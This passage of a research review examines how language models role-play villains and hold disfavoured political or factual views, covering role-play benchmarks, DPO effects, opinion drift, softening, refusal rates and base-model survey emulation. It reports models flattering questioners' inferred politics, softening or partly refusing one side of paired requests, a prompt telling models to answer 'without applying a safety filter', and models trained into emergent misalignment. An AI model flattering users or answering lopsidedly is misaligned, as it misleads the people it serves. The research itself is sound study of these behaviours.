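Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, ran a more controlled experiment. They wrote profiles for 211 characters, all with the same 28 fields, such as goals, morality, relationships and skills. Of these characters, 109 were well known from films, television, animation and games, and 102 were invented for the study. GPT-4o rated the morality of each profile from 1 to 10, and these ratings were used to split the characters into 106 moral and 105 immoral ones. On a sample of 40, its classification matched the majority vote of three human annotators 90% of the time.

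The profiles of moral and immoral characters were similar in length and detail. Moral profiles averaged 609 words and 155 separate facts, and immoral ones 570 words and 142 facts. Villains' lower scores are therefore unlikely to be due to much shorter or less detailed profiles.

Jun and colleagues tested five open models on CoSER, a benchmark of long conversations between characters. In each conversation, one model played three characters from the same work for 18 turns. GPT-4o then listed the conversation's flaws and scored it on how human the characters seemed, how well they matched their profiles, and how good the story was. Jun and colleagues classed a conversation as immoral if at least two of its three characters were immoral.

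| Overall CoSER score | Moral | Immoral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24.88 | 18.88 | 6.00 |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.06 | 29.66 | 8.40 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35.04 | 29.15 | 5.89 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 26.81 | 20.28 | 6.53 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.82 | 35.60 | 9.22 |

Immoral conversations scored 5.9 to 9.2 points (about 17 to 24%) lower. The DeepSeek figure is doubtful because a more detailed table in the same paper gives a gap of 5.22, which matches the average of that table's three component scores. Either way, every model scored lower on immoral conversations. By comparison, it made little difference whether a character was famous or invented, or whether the profile was a list of fields or a prose description.

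A judge biased against villains could produce the same pattern, so human ratings are an important check. Jun and colleagues asked three people to rate a sample of outputs from two models on a five-point scale and told them not to reward or penalize a character's morality. On the CoSER conversations, a Qwen model scored 3.19 for moral characters and 2.69 for immoral ones, while Mistral scored 3.63 and 3.39. Like GPT-4o's ratings, these were lower for immoral characters, although only one person rated each output.

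Storyline quality scores were also 3.9 to 8.6 points lower in immoral conversations. This suggests that some of the gap arises because scenes full of hostile characters are harder to write well, even if the model follows each character's profile perfectly.

### Rewriting heroes as villains

Jun and colleagues checked whether the score depends on a character's morality rather than some other difference between the groups. They had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reverse the morality of each profile. It rewrote every field except basic facts such as name, age and appearance, while keeping the length, detail and style about the same. Two models then played the rewritten characters.

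| Change in CoSER score | Moral to immoral | Immoral to moral |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | −22.17 | +3.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −19.89 | +1.79 |

Turning heroes into villains lowered scores sharply, and turning villains into heroes raised them a little. Morality therefore affects the score, but the imbalance suggests that rewriting itself also lowers it. If rewriting has the same effect in both directions, it lowers the score by about 9 points, and the change in morality shifts it by 11 to 13.

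The assumption of equal damage may be wrong. Rewritten Qwen villains averaged 15.89, far below the 29.66 of characters who were immoral from the start, so the rewritten villains may be cruder or more extreme than the originals. A famous hero also keeps his name when his profile becomes cruel, so the model has to override what it learned about him from its training text, much as it does when playing a liberal with a conservative opinion.

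Jun and colleagues also tried reversing only the goal in a character's profile. For moral characters, this lowered the CoSER score by 12.1 points with Qwen and 14.7 with DeepSeek, while for immoral characters it raised the score by 0.3 and 1.2. They argue that the moral content must be responsible, because nothing else in the profile changed. But the edit also makes the profile contradict itself. A character who wants to ruin his neighbors but is compassionate in every other field is difficult to play for reasons unrelated to safety training.

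### One model before and after DPO

The rewrites show that moral content matters, but they can't show which stage of training is responsible. To find out, Jun and colleagues used OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions saved at several stages of post-training. They tested the model after SFT, DPO, and a final stage of reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers.

| CoSER score | After SFT | After DPO | After final RL |
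|---|---|---|---|
| Character fidelity, moral | 15.88 | 16.67 | 15.24 |
| Character fidelity, immoral | 13.44 | 7.01 | 7.58 |
| Storyline quality, moral | 32.45 | 46.08 | 49.71 |
| Storyline quality, immoral | 26.66 | 39.95 | 42.72 |
| Overall, moral | 19.70 | 25.42 | 26.81 |
| Overall, immoral | 15.37 | 17.79 | 20.28 |
| Overall gap | 4.33 | 7.63 | 6.53 |

DPO widened the overall gap from 4.33 to 7.63 points. (The paper gives the first figure as 4.53, which doesn't match its scores.) DPO also cut character fidelity for immoral characters almost in half, from 13.44 to 7.01, while fidelity for moral characters rose slightly. This is the most direct evidence here that preference training can make a model worse at playing people with traits the training disfavors.

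After DPO, immoral characters matched their profiles less well, but their overall score still went up because DPO made the stories much better. That score alone is therefore a misleading measure of how well the model portrays villains. The final stage of training raised the overall score again but recovered very little of the lost fidelity.

The overall gap looks less dramatic as a share of the moral characters' score. It was 22% after SFT, 30% after DPO and 24% after the final stage, so it ended about where it started. Character fidelity matters more for an accurate portrayal, and there the relative gap grew. Immoral characters scored 15% below moral ones after SFT and 50% below them in the finished model.

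A gap in the overall score existed before DPO, so preference training can't be the whole explanation. SFT may already teach a model to be agreeable. Villains may also be harder for any model to write because, as Jun and colleagues acknowledge, immoral profiles contain more conflict and harm. Testing the base model might have helped separate these explanations, but they didn't do so.

The comparison also covers one model family and one set of preference data, so it can't show whether the loss comes from DPO itself or from the particular answers this model learned to prefer. Jun and colleagues report that the fidelity gap was not statistically significant after SFT and was highly significant after DPO, but they don't test whether the gap changed significantly between the two stages.

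This result seems to conflict with the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which DPO made Tülu 2 models better at voicing atypical people and left the gap about the same. But the two experiments measured different things. Liu and colleagues recorded only which side a statement took, and their atypical people, such as a liberal who wants a larger military, are not people a model learns to avoid resembling. DPO could make a model better at taking an assigned side while making the liars and bullies it plays less convincing.

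### A toxicity score built into the benchmark

Jun and colleagues also report that immoral characters scored 0.20 to 0.35 points lower on a second benchmark, *PersonaGym* (2024), which rates single answers to interview questions from 1 to 5. But most of this gap comes from how the benchmark defines a good answer.

The overall score is the average of the scores on five tasks. Four of them test whether the character chooses a suitable action, explains it, speaks in the right style and stays consistent with the profile. The fifth uses provocative questions about sensitive topics. *MOA* (2025), which uses the same benchmark to evaluate role-playing models, explains that appropriate responses score higher on this task than toxic ones. *PsyAgent* (2026) also treats a higher score on it as better. A model that gives a bigoted character a bigoted answer therefore loses points, even though the answer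 fits the character.

The table shows how much lower immoral characters scored than moral ones. A negative number means that they scored higher.

| Gap in points | Toxicity task | All five tasks | Without the toxicity task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.88 | 0.35 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.48 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 1.27 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 1.22 | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.32 | 0.29 | 0.02 |

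Without the toxicity task, the gap almost disappears in all five models. The low toxicity scores mean that the judge found the immoral characters' answers more toxic, which is weak evidence that models can play unpleasant people. Jun and colleagues don't break down the rewriting experiment's results on this benchmark by task, so much of the change they found could also come from the toxicity task.

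The human ratings suggest that a small gap may remain. On a scale that didn't mark down toxic answers, raters scored a Qwen model 0.21 points higher for moral characters than for immoral ones, and Mistral 0.13 points higher. With one rater per sample, differences this small could be noise. Scores on the other four tasks were mostly between 4.4 and 4.9 out of 5, which leaves little room for a gap to appear.

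CoSER has no toxicity task, so its larger gap doesn't come from this rule. The benchmarks may differ partly because a character in an interview only has to state a view or choose an action once, while a character in a long scene has to keep acting on selfish motives as other people respond.

### Toxic characters on a moral questionnaire

Models can also report a cruel person's values when asked directly. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) gave GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B eight toxic personas, including a gossip columnist who enjoys humiliating people, a hedge-fund executive who sees compassion as weakness, and a vengeful prison guard. The models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in each role. Its 30 scored items, each rated from 0 to 5, cover five areas of moral concern: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

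The toxic personas consistently scored low on care and fairness, even when they scored at the top of the scale on loyalty, authority or purity. Without a persona, the same models emphasized care and fairness more than authority and purity. The prompt therefore moved them from their default values toward the character's.

Costa and Vicente had trained versions of the models on insecure computer code, which made them behave badly in general. They ran this test to see whether those versions had simply adopted a villainous personality. The retrained models kept high scores for care and fairness, unlike the toxic personas, so at least on this questionnaire they had not.

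The questionnaire is a fairly easy test of fidelity, because a prompt that describes someone who sees compassion as weakness nearly gives away the answers about care. Costa and Vicente also had no human answers to compare with, so their results show that the models' answers shifted in the right direction but not whether they shifted by the right amount. And a manipulative person might well claim on a questionnaire to care about others, so a model that always gives such a character's true values is describing the character accurately but not playing it.

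Models may have more trouble staying in character when they make decisions than when they rate values. *RoleCDE* (2026) tested several widely used models on dilemmas in which a character's values conflict with ordinary morality. The models systematically chose the moral option over the one that fit the role, even when the prompt clearly specified the role. This tendency varied greatly with the type of role but little with the difficulty of the dilemma. A model playing the hedge-fund executive might therefore rate compassion as unimportant but still have him spare a struggling company.

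Yi, Jun, Costa and their colleagues tested immoral characters on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may follow a profile more closely, but better writing doesn't necessarily mean they do, since OLMo's stories improved while its villains became less faithful.

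## Do models soften or refuse disfavored political and factual views?

Social scientists also want to simulate climate skeptics, hardline partisans and other real people whose views developers may have trained a model to avoid. On questionnaires, recent models rarely refuse these roles, and a prompt can change their answers substantially. They are worse at simulating people who combine left-wing and right-wing positions. When models write arguments, they soften some political views more than opposing ones, but the clearest measurements of this don't involve personas. Two early studies found a different failure, in which simulated people started with the requested view and then abandoned it.

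### Simulated people who change their minds

*Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents* (Chuang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) simulated groups of ten agents discussing claims known to be true or false, such as the claim that global warming is a government conspiracy. Each agent was GPT-3.5 Turbo prompted with a name, a political leaning, an occupation and an initial opinion. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet, and another read it and described its reaction. A separate model scored that reaction from −2 (strongly disagree with the claim) to 2 (strongly agree).

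The 15 topics came from science, history and common sense, and each had a true version and a false one. Initial opinions were evenly spread, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.49. In some runs, the agents' prompt also included an instruction to "completely dismiss information that contradicts your beliefs".

| Claim | Instruction to dismiss contrary information | Average final opinion | Standard deviation |
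|---|---|---|---|
| False | No | −1.33 | 0.60 |
| False | Yes | −0.90 | 1.24 |
| True | No | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| True | Yes | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Without the instruction, the agents moved toward the truth and toward each other. This was clearest for false science claims, where the average reached −1.70 and the standard deviation fell to 0.27. Almost all agents, including those that began as firm believers, ended up firmly rejecting those claims. Each agent read only about ten tweets, which would rarely convert a committed climate skeptic. Chuang and colleagues conclude that such agents are of limited use for studying people who resist a scientific consensus.

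Opinions moved 1.33 points against the false claims but only 0.52 points in favor of the true ones. A pull toward the truth doesn't fully explain this, since it should have moved opinions equally far on both. If two tendencies add together, the agents shifted about 0.9 points toward the truth and about 0.4 points toward disagreeing with any claim. The tendency to disagree may come from the wording, since every claim began with "Theory XYZ", which sounds dubious.

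The instruction kept opinions from converging but didn't fully stop agents from giving up false beliefs. If every neutral or mildly skeptical agent had moved to full rejection and every believer had kept their view, the average would have been −0.6. It was −0.90, so some believers probably changed their minds anyway.

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found a similar drift on political questions. They created 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents, each with a life story that included positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. The agents debated these topics and rated the seriousness of each problem from 0 to 10 before the debate and after every round. A third agent, prompted only with "You are an American", showed the model's default opinion. The researchers ran each debate setup 40 times and got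 similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, Mistral 7B and Solar 10.7B.

The default agent held its position while the partisan agents moved toward it. If the default agent leaned toward one party, the agent from the other party shifted the most. Most of the change came in the first round, and the partisan agents also shifted when the default agent wasn't in the debate.

The partisans might have become more moderate simply because the models were agreeable. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models with alignment training tended toward consensus even without personas. But in the debates, pairs of Republicans also became more moderate, with no opponent to compromise with. Like-minded people usually push each other toward more extreme views. This evidence is suggestive at best, because a rating near the end of a scale has little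 room to become more extreme.

A training experiment gives better evidence that a model's default opinion matters. Taubenfeld and colleagues had a partisan agent answer 100 political questions 20 times each, then trained Mistral on the 2,000 answers. After training, agents drifted toward the new leaning even though their life stories were unchanged. Liu and colleagues, however, found that a model's default opinion is a poor predictor of which views it can voice in a single statement. Both results can hold, because a model may express the requested view once and still drift back toward its default over several turns.

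A classical account of social influence, the Friedkin–Johnsen model, can help distinguish persuasion from a pull that comes from the language model itself. In this account, a person's next opinion is a weighted average of what others think now and what that person thought at the start:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\,x_i(0)$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is person $i$'s opinion at time $t$, the weights $w_{ij}$ are non-negative and add up to 1 for each person, and $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, is how open the person is to influence. An average can't leave the range of the numbers that go into it, so a group that starts between 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale can't end at 4. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) found that groups of agents from some model families do leave their starting range, while groups from other families stay inside it. Averaging alone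 can't move a group outside its range, so something else in those models must also be moving the opinions. But that experiment concerned deliberation in general, and the evidence that political personas drift comes from models released in 2023.

### Which political positions are hardest to reach?

The political audits of 2026 mostly use questionnaires, so they test whether a model gives answers that fit its persona, but not whether it keeps to them in an argument. Besides the single-topic personas described earlier, Bućan and colleagues gave their seven commercial models personas that combined an economic position with a social one. Some combinations were familiar (left-wing and progressive, or right-wing and traditional) and others were mixed (left-wing and traditional, or right-wing and progressive). Each combination is a corner of a square with 100-point sides, and its center is 71 points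 from every corner.

| Model | Distance from familiar corners | Distance from mixed corners | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 24.3 | 35.6 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 25.4 | 36.1 | 10.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 31.7 | 42.0 | 10.4 |
| GPT-5 | 31.9 | 44.8 | 12.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8 | 52.2 | 10.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 43.7 | 49.5 | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 8.0 |

Every model's answers landed farther from the mixed corners than from the familiar ones, by 5.8 to 12.9 points. But the choice of model mattered more than the type of persona. Grok came closer to the mixed corners than Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek came to the familiar ones. Those three stayed fairly close to their default answers whichever corner the prompt specified.

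The questionnaire mixes its scales, which could explain part of the gap. A left-wing, traditional person might answer sincerely and still not score in the corner. Scores from real people with these views would show how close to it a faithful simulation should come.

The follow-up described earlier covered economics and government authority, and its mixed positions were the authoritarian left and the libertarian right. Six of the seven models missed these positions by 2.7 to 11.4 points more than they missed the familiar ones. The seventh, Grok, reached both kinds about equally well.

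Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) also found that the authoritarian left was the hardest position for models to voice. They gave the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire, to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families. The personas covered four political quadrants and centrism, using either a short label or a description of the person's principles. For each persona, they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording and answer order so that the result wouldn't depend on a single phrasing.

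They measure success by the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer points toward the persona's side. Random answers would score 0.50. The table averages their results over seven models and leaves out the smallest, which scored at chance for every persona.

| Persona | Economic questions | Social questions |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian left | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Libertarian right | 0.68 | 0.63 |
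| Authoritarian right | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritarian left | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The authoritarian-left persona drew left-wing economic answers more reliably than any other persona, but its social answers were no more authoritarian than chance. The models could give authoritarian answers, since the authoritarian-right persona scored 0.67 on the same questions, but they mostly failed to when the persona was also left-wing. The gap remained in larger models. The largest Gemma model scored 0.81 on social questions as the authoritarian right and 0.53 as the authoritarian left.

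This resembles the trouble Liu and colleagues' models had with a liberal who wants a larger military, but some of these apparent failures may be accurate portrayals. A Gemma model playing the authoritarian left rejected a statement of racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality. This counted as a failure because the questionnaire scores agreement with the statement as authoritarian. But a dogmatic communist might well give the same answer. Another answer rejected "an eye for an eye" in favor of rehabilitation, which is harder to defend as a portrayal of someone who wants a strict state. Debevc and colleagues don't estimate how common each kind of case is.

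Detailed descriptions moved the larger models further toward the economic extremes than short labels did, while models with fewer than 8 billion parameters responded about the same to both. A detailed description specifies more than a label such as "authoritarian left", but the extra detail probably helps only if the model can work out what a stated principle implies for a particular question.

### Are right-wing and authoritarian views harder?

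Several results suggest that preference training does not make right-wing views harder to voice, despite Llama 2-Chat's smaller gains on conservative stances. Bernardelle and colleagues gave open models short biographies of invented people in *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024) and *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025). The second study used seven models and 200,000 biographies, and larger models shifted further. According to Bućan and colleagues' summary of this work, the models responded more strongly to right-authoritarian cues than to left-libertarian ones.

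Bućan and colleagues attribute such asymmetries, including those between their own economic personas, to the models' left-libertarian starting point. Debevc and colleagues' results show the same pattern on social questions. Without a persona, about 30% of the largest Gemma model's social answers were on the authoritarian side. The authoritarian-right persona raised that share by 51 points, to 81%. The libertarian-left persona raised the libertarian share by only 24 points, from 70% to 94%, but the model still matched this persona better than the authoritarian one.

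In the commercial models, a hardline authoritarian persona lowered the average score on a 100-point scale of support for liberty from about 56 to about 6, while a radical libertarian persona raised it to about 85. The starting score left more room to fall than to rise, but this explains only part of the difference, because the authoritarian persona also brought the models closer to its extreme, about 6 points away compared with 15 for the libertarian persona. Training doesn't stop these models from selecting authoritarian answers for a character who believes in them.

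Left-wing personas also had a limit, as five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers when playing a revolutionary leftist than when playing a less radical one. Guardrails against extreme views could cause this. The questionnaire could too, because it scores moderate reforms as left-wing and a revolutionary might reject them.

*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tests how models' answers to survey questions change with the stated politics of the person asking. It does not test role-play, because the prompts give the model no role. On 500 questions that sharply divide the parties, the answers of six commercial and open models were closer to those of Democrats than Republicans 70 to 77% of the time when the questioner's politics were not stated. The figure fell to between 14 and 43% when each question began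 with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," and rose to between 85 and 93% when the questioner was a progressive Democrat.

In a separate test with 30 questions, Törnberg and Schimmel asked the models to guess which answer the questioner wanted to hear. On average, the models guessed the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the prompt gave no identity and 19% of the time when the questioner was a conservative Republican.

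The audit is still relevant to role-play, because a model that tells conservatives what they want to hear can evidently produce conservative answers. But the audit doesn't show that the model could play a conservative in front of a liberal audience. If the model adjusts to its listener, a simulated conservative might drift toward a progressive interviewer's views.

Törnberg and Schimmel consider whether the models treated the sentence as an instruction to answer like a conservative. They argue that this isn't the whole explanation, partly because the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80 across the six models). That pattern is weak evidence, because models that followed such an instruction equally well would end up in about the same place, and those that started further left would also move further. The models' guesses about what the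 questioner wanted are better evidence that they respond to an audience.

### Measuring softening with mirrored prompts

Free-text answers can show softening, which questionnaires with fixed answers can't, but a judge needs something to compare them with. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's responses to the same request about two politically opposed subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, or Obama and Reagan. If the model argues bluntly for one and adds warnings and caveats for the other, it has softened the second relative to the first.

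Their benchmark has 50 pairs of subjects and prompts the model to argue both for and against each one. A judge model then scores the answers in two ways. For sentiment consistency, it rates the framing of the two answers together as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias, using a list of 38 techniques such as selective caveats and a stricter standard of proof for one side. For helpfulness consistency, it rates each answer separately as unhelpful, partly helpful or helpful.

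| Model | Sentiment consistency, % | Helpfulness consistency, % |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2 | 78.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9 | 51.6 |

If the three sentiment grades count as 0, 0.5 and 1, a model with slight bias in every pair would score 50%. All the models in the table score below that.

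Both scores are necessary because a model can do well on either one for the wrong reason. A model that hedges every answer treats both sides equally, so it scores well on sentiment but poorly on helpfulness. A model that writes propaganda for whichever side the prompt names scores well on helpfulness but poorly on sentiment. Despite its name, helpfulness consistency doesn't compare the two sides, so a score of 75% could mean that the model is moderately helpful to both or fully helpful to one and much less so to the other.

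In one example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long critique of Christianity but declined to write what it called a blanket attack on Islam. It offered instead to criticize particular doctrines and movements, which it distinguished from ordinary Muslims. It refused part of the request and softened the rest, so a single refusal rate would miss much of the difference between the two responses.

Models treat the two sides more equally in whether they help than in how they write. On a separate benchmark of paired political requests, which checks whether a model helps both sides or declines both, GPT-5.5 scored 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 91%, but Grok 4.3 scored only 53%. The prompts and scoring differ from those of the sentiment test, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a model can pass a check for unequal refusals and still frame the two sides differently.

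Removing the difference can also make answers less helpful. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models a system prompt Anthropic wrote to encourage even-handedness, sentiment consistency rose and helpfulness fell by about the same amount. Rewarding both qualities during training avoided this trade-off in Qwen3-14B, which reached 61.5% on sentiment consistency and 95.1% on helpfulness. The training and the evaluation used different judge models but the same list of techniques, so some of the improvement may be limited to the techniques on that list.

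The sentiment score doesn't show which side a model softens. It can also count justified differences as bias, because paired subjects rarely have equally good arguments and evidence. GPT-5.5 judged the reported results, including its own, although the ranking of the models held with other judges.

The main limitation for simulating people is that the models were prompted to write an argument, not to speak as a person. A model that adds caveats to a case for gun rights might drop them when it plays an angry gun owner, because the caveats would be out of character. The same method would work with personas. For example, researchers could compare how bluntly a model writes as a liberal who wants more military spending and as a conservative who wants less.

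### How often do models refuse?

Refusals were very rare in the political role-play tests. Bućan and colleagues explicitly allowed DeepSeek V3.1 to refuse questions while playing three extreme personas, and it refused 5 of 420 (1.2%), one as the authoritarian persona and four as the libertarian and economic-left ones. In the two follow-ups with combined personas, seven models gave 19,600 answers in character, and none was missing after one retry. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused seven questions in those follow-ups, all among the 700 it received without a persona. A persona may make refusal less likely because the model doesn't have to present the opinion as its own.

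The models also rarely chose the neutral option when playing these personas. They chose it for 2% of questions as the revolutionary leftist and less than 1% as the hardline authoritarian or the radical libertarian, compared with 38% without a persona. The fixed options may exaggerate this decisiveness, because they don't allow a qualified answer.

Debevc and colleagues also let their models explain an answer in free text before choosing an option. A search for refusal phrases flagged only 0.04% of the authoritarian-left persona's explanations on social questions, so refusal can't explain why that persona missed its target so often. But the search was strict and could overlook answers that avoid the question without using a standard refusal phrase.

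Softening in these explanations is much harder to count. A search for qualifying language flagged 28.6% of them, but it matched ordinary uses of "however" as well as hedges. Automated judges' ratings agreed on which side an explanation took, but not on how direct it was or how well it fit the persona.

One prompt variation gives weak evidence that models hold back some answers. In the free-text test without a persona, telling models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised agreement with the statement about racial superiority by an average of 1.32 points on a scale from 0 to 3. But it also raised agreement with a statement about astrology by 1.20 points, so much of the effect may be a general tendency to agree with whatever the prompt asserts. The instruction made personas more faithful in 18 of 48 comparisons and less faithful in 15.

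These low refusal rates come from political questionnaires and are informative only for that kind of task. Asking a model to tick "strongly agree" as a hardline authoritarian is a much milder request than asking it to write a recruitment speech for a violent extremist. A model simulating a vaccine refuser might refuse less often when answering a survey than when trying to persuade other parents. Similarly, agreeing with a hostile statement as a prejudiced respondent is different from writing a new one.

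### Fixed answers, free text and older models

The evidence for each failure comes from a different kind of test:

| Failure | Fixed answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | Found in 2026 tests of mixed political positions, though the questionnaires may exaggerate it | A few examples for the authoritarian left |
| Softening | Fixed answers can't show it | Found in recent models that argue for a side, without personas |
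| Refusal | Very rare for political personas | Very rare in explanations of questionnaire answers |
| Drift during a conversation | Single questions can't show it | Found in political personas on 2023 models |

A current model asked to fill in a survey as a climate skeptic will probably answer, and the main risk is that its answers won't match a real skeptic's. Simulating a skeptic in a town meeting is riskier, because the model would have to argue bluntly and stay unconvinced for many turns. The 2023 agents did not stay unconvinced, and the questionnaires can't show whether newer models have improved.

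## Are models better simulators of opinion before post-training?

Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jun and colleagues tested a base model, so their experiments can't show whether the failures existed before post-training. Other researchers have compared base models with the post-trained models built from them. The variation in base models' answers is usually closer to that of real people's answers, while post-trained models are usually better at predicting what percentage of a group will give each answer. These comparisons cover groups and conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about how well models simulate an atypical person, such as a liberal who wants a larger military.

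### Two ways to simulate a survey

Suppose a researcher wants to know how liberals would answer "Should military spending go up, stay the same or go down?" The researcher could prompt a model 100 times to answer as a liberal and count the answers, or ask it once what percentage of liberals would choose each option. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) calls the first method emulation and the second estimation.

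The same model can give different results with the two methods. It may correctly estimate that a fifth of liberals want more spending but still answer "go down" every time it plays a liberal, because that is the most likely single answer. An estimate also gives only the size of the hawkish minority, not what its members would say, so a researcher who needs interview transcripts or participants for a simulated debate has to use emulation.

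Grief-Albert and colleagues measure accuracy mainly with total variation distance (TVD):

$$\text{TVD}(H,M) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |H(i) - M(i)|$$

$H(i)$ is the share of real people who choose option $i$, and $M(i)$ is the share in the simulation. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The numbers below are invented.

| | Go up | Stay the same | Go down | TVD from real liberals |
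|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real liberals | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0 |
| Simulated panel A | 10% | 20% | 70% | 0.20 |
| Simulated panel B | 0% | 30% | 70% | 0.20 |

Panel A differs from the real group by 10, 10 and 20 percentage points. The TVD is half the total, or 20 points, which means 20 of every 100 simulated liberals would have to change their answer to match the real group. Panel B has the same TVD even though it has no hawks, so a low TVD doesn't guarantee that a panel includes a small minority. The Wasserstein distance, which also counts how many steps along the scale the answers have to move, is 0.3 for panel A and 0.4 for panel B.

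### The same survey before and after post-training

Grief-Albert and colleagues tested three matched pairs: Qwen3 14B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. They asked the models 59 four-option questions from a 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality, such as how people would describe their household's finances. They then compared the models' answers with those of the US public and of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

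For emulation, each base model continued an interview in which the participant had already said, for example, that they were a Democrat. Each post-trained model was instructed to answer as a person with that attribute. Without seeing the answer options, the models wrote 100 free-text replies per question, and another language model matched each reply to an option. That model agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a sample of 200 (Cohen's kappa was 0.66).

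For estimation, the models gave a percentage for each option. The table shows the average TVD over the seven conditions, where lower is better.

| | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

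The base models were better at emulation in every pair and condition. The post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs, while the 7B models were about equal. Grief-Albert and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 only on estimation, where it did best of all, at 0.142.

The base models' emulation was still not very accurate. Assigning 25% to each option would give an average TVD of 0.271, and the base models were more accurate than this guess in only 11 of 21 comparisons. They beat it every time for Democrats and very liberal people but never for Republicans or very conservative people. This difference is mostly because real conservatives' answers were more evenly spread, which made the even guess more accurate for them. The base models' errors were only slightly larger for the conservative groups. On Wasserstein distance, the base models beat the guess in 20 of 21 comparisons,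 so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

A researcher who only needs percentages would do better to ask a larger post-trained model for an estimate. The post-trained Qwen3 14B's estimates were closer to the real distribution than its base model's emulated answers (a distance of 0.213 versus 0.263), and the same was true of OLMo 3 32B.

Post-training increased the emulation error more for very conservative people (from a TVD of 0.28 to 0.50, averaged over the three pairs) than for very liberal ones (from 0.27 to 0.40). This could mean that post-training makes very conservative people especially hard to emulate, though much of the difference comes from Qwen3 14B, and the error rose by about the same amount for Republicans as for Democrats.

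In the emulation test, only the base models received an interview to continue, so some of their advantage may come from the prompt format. The base versions of Qwen3 also did better at every size from 0.6B to 14B in a second test, which used the probability each model gave to each answer option, but the prompts again differed between base and post-trained models.

### How much weight does a group label get?

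Grief-Albert and colleagues also calculated the TVD between each pair of the six simulated groups and compared it with the distance between the real groups. The average distance between simulated groups was 66 to 70% of the human average in the base models and 2.0 to 2.2 times the human average in the post-trained models.

To see how this affects dissenters, suppose that 20% of liberals and 50% of conservatives want higher military spending, and that a simulation keeps the midpoint between the groups at 35%.

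| Share who want higher spending | Liberals | Conservatives | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 20% | 50% | 30 |
| Difference shrunk to 70% | 24.5% | 45.5% | 21 |
| Difference doubled | 5% | 65% | 60 |

If a panel of 100 liberals included 20 hawks, the base model's simulation of it would have about 25 and the post-trained model's would have 5. The base model makes the groups too similar and adds a few dissenters, while the post-trained model removes most of them.

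Bang and colleagues found that party predicts simulated opinions too well in recent post-trained models. In the matched pairs, the base models from the same families made the opposite error, with party predicting opinions too weakly. This adds evidence that post-training contributes to the problem, since we would expect the base models to exaggerate too if the models had simply learned exaggerated stereotypes from their training text.

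The exaggeration could arise even if the post-trained models judge the differences between groups correctly. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, a model that always gives each group's most common answer would show 100% support in the first group and none in the second. The post-trained models' replies were very repetitive. They shared 8 to 14 times as many two-word sequences with one another as the base models' replies did, even though Grief-Albert and colleagues had raised the sampling temperature, which makes output more random. Either stereotyping or repetition could cause the exaggeration, and both remove dissenters from the simulated group.

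The base models were also better at reproducing which groups are far apart and which are close. The rank correlation between model and human distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the post-trained models. In the OLMo 32B pair, however, post-training made the groups much more distinct but barely changed the correlation (0.61 before and 0.59 after).

### Questions that divide people

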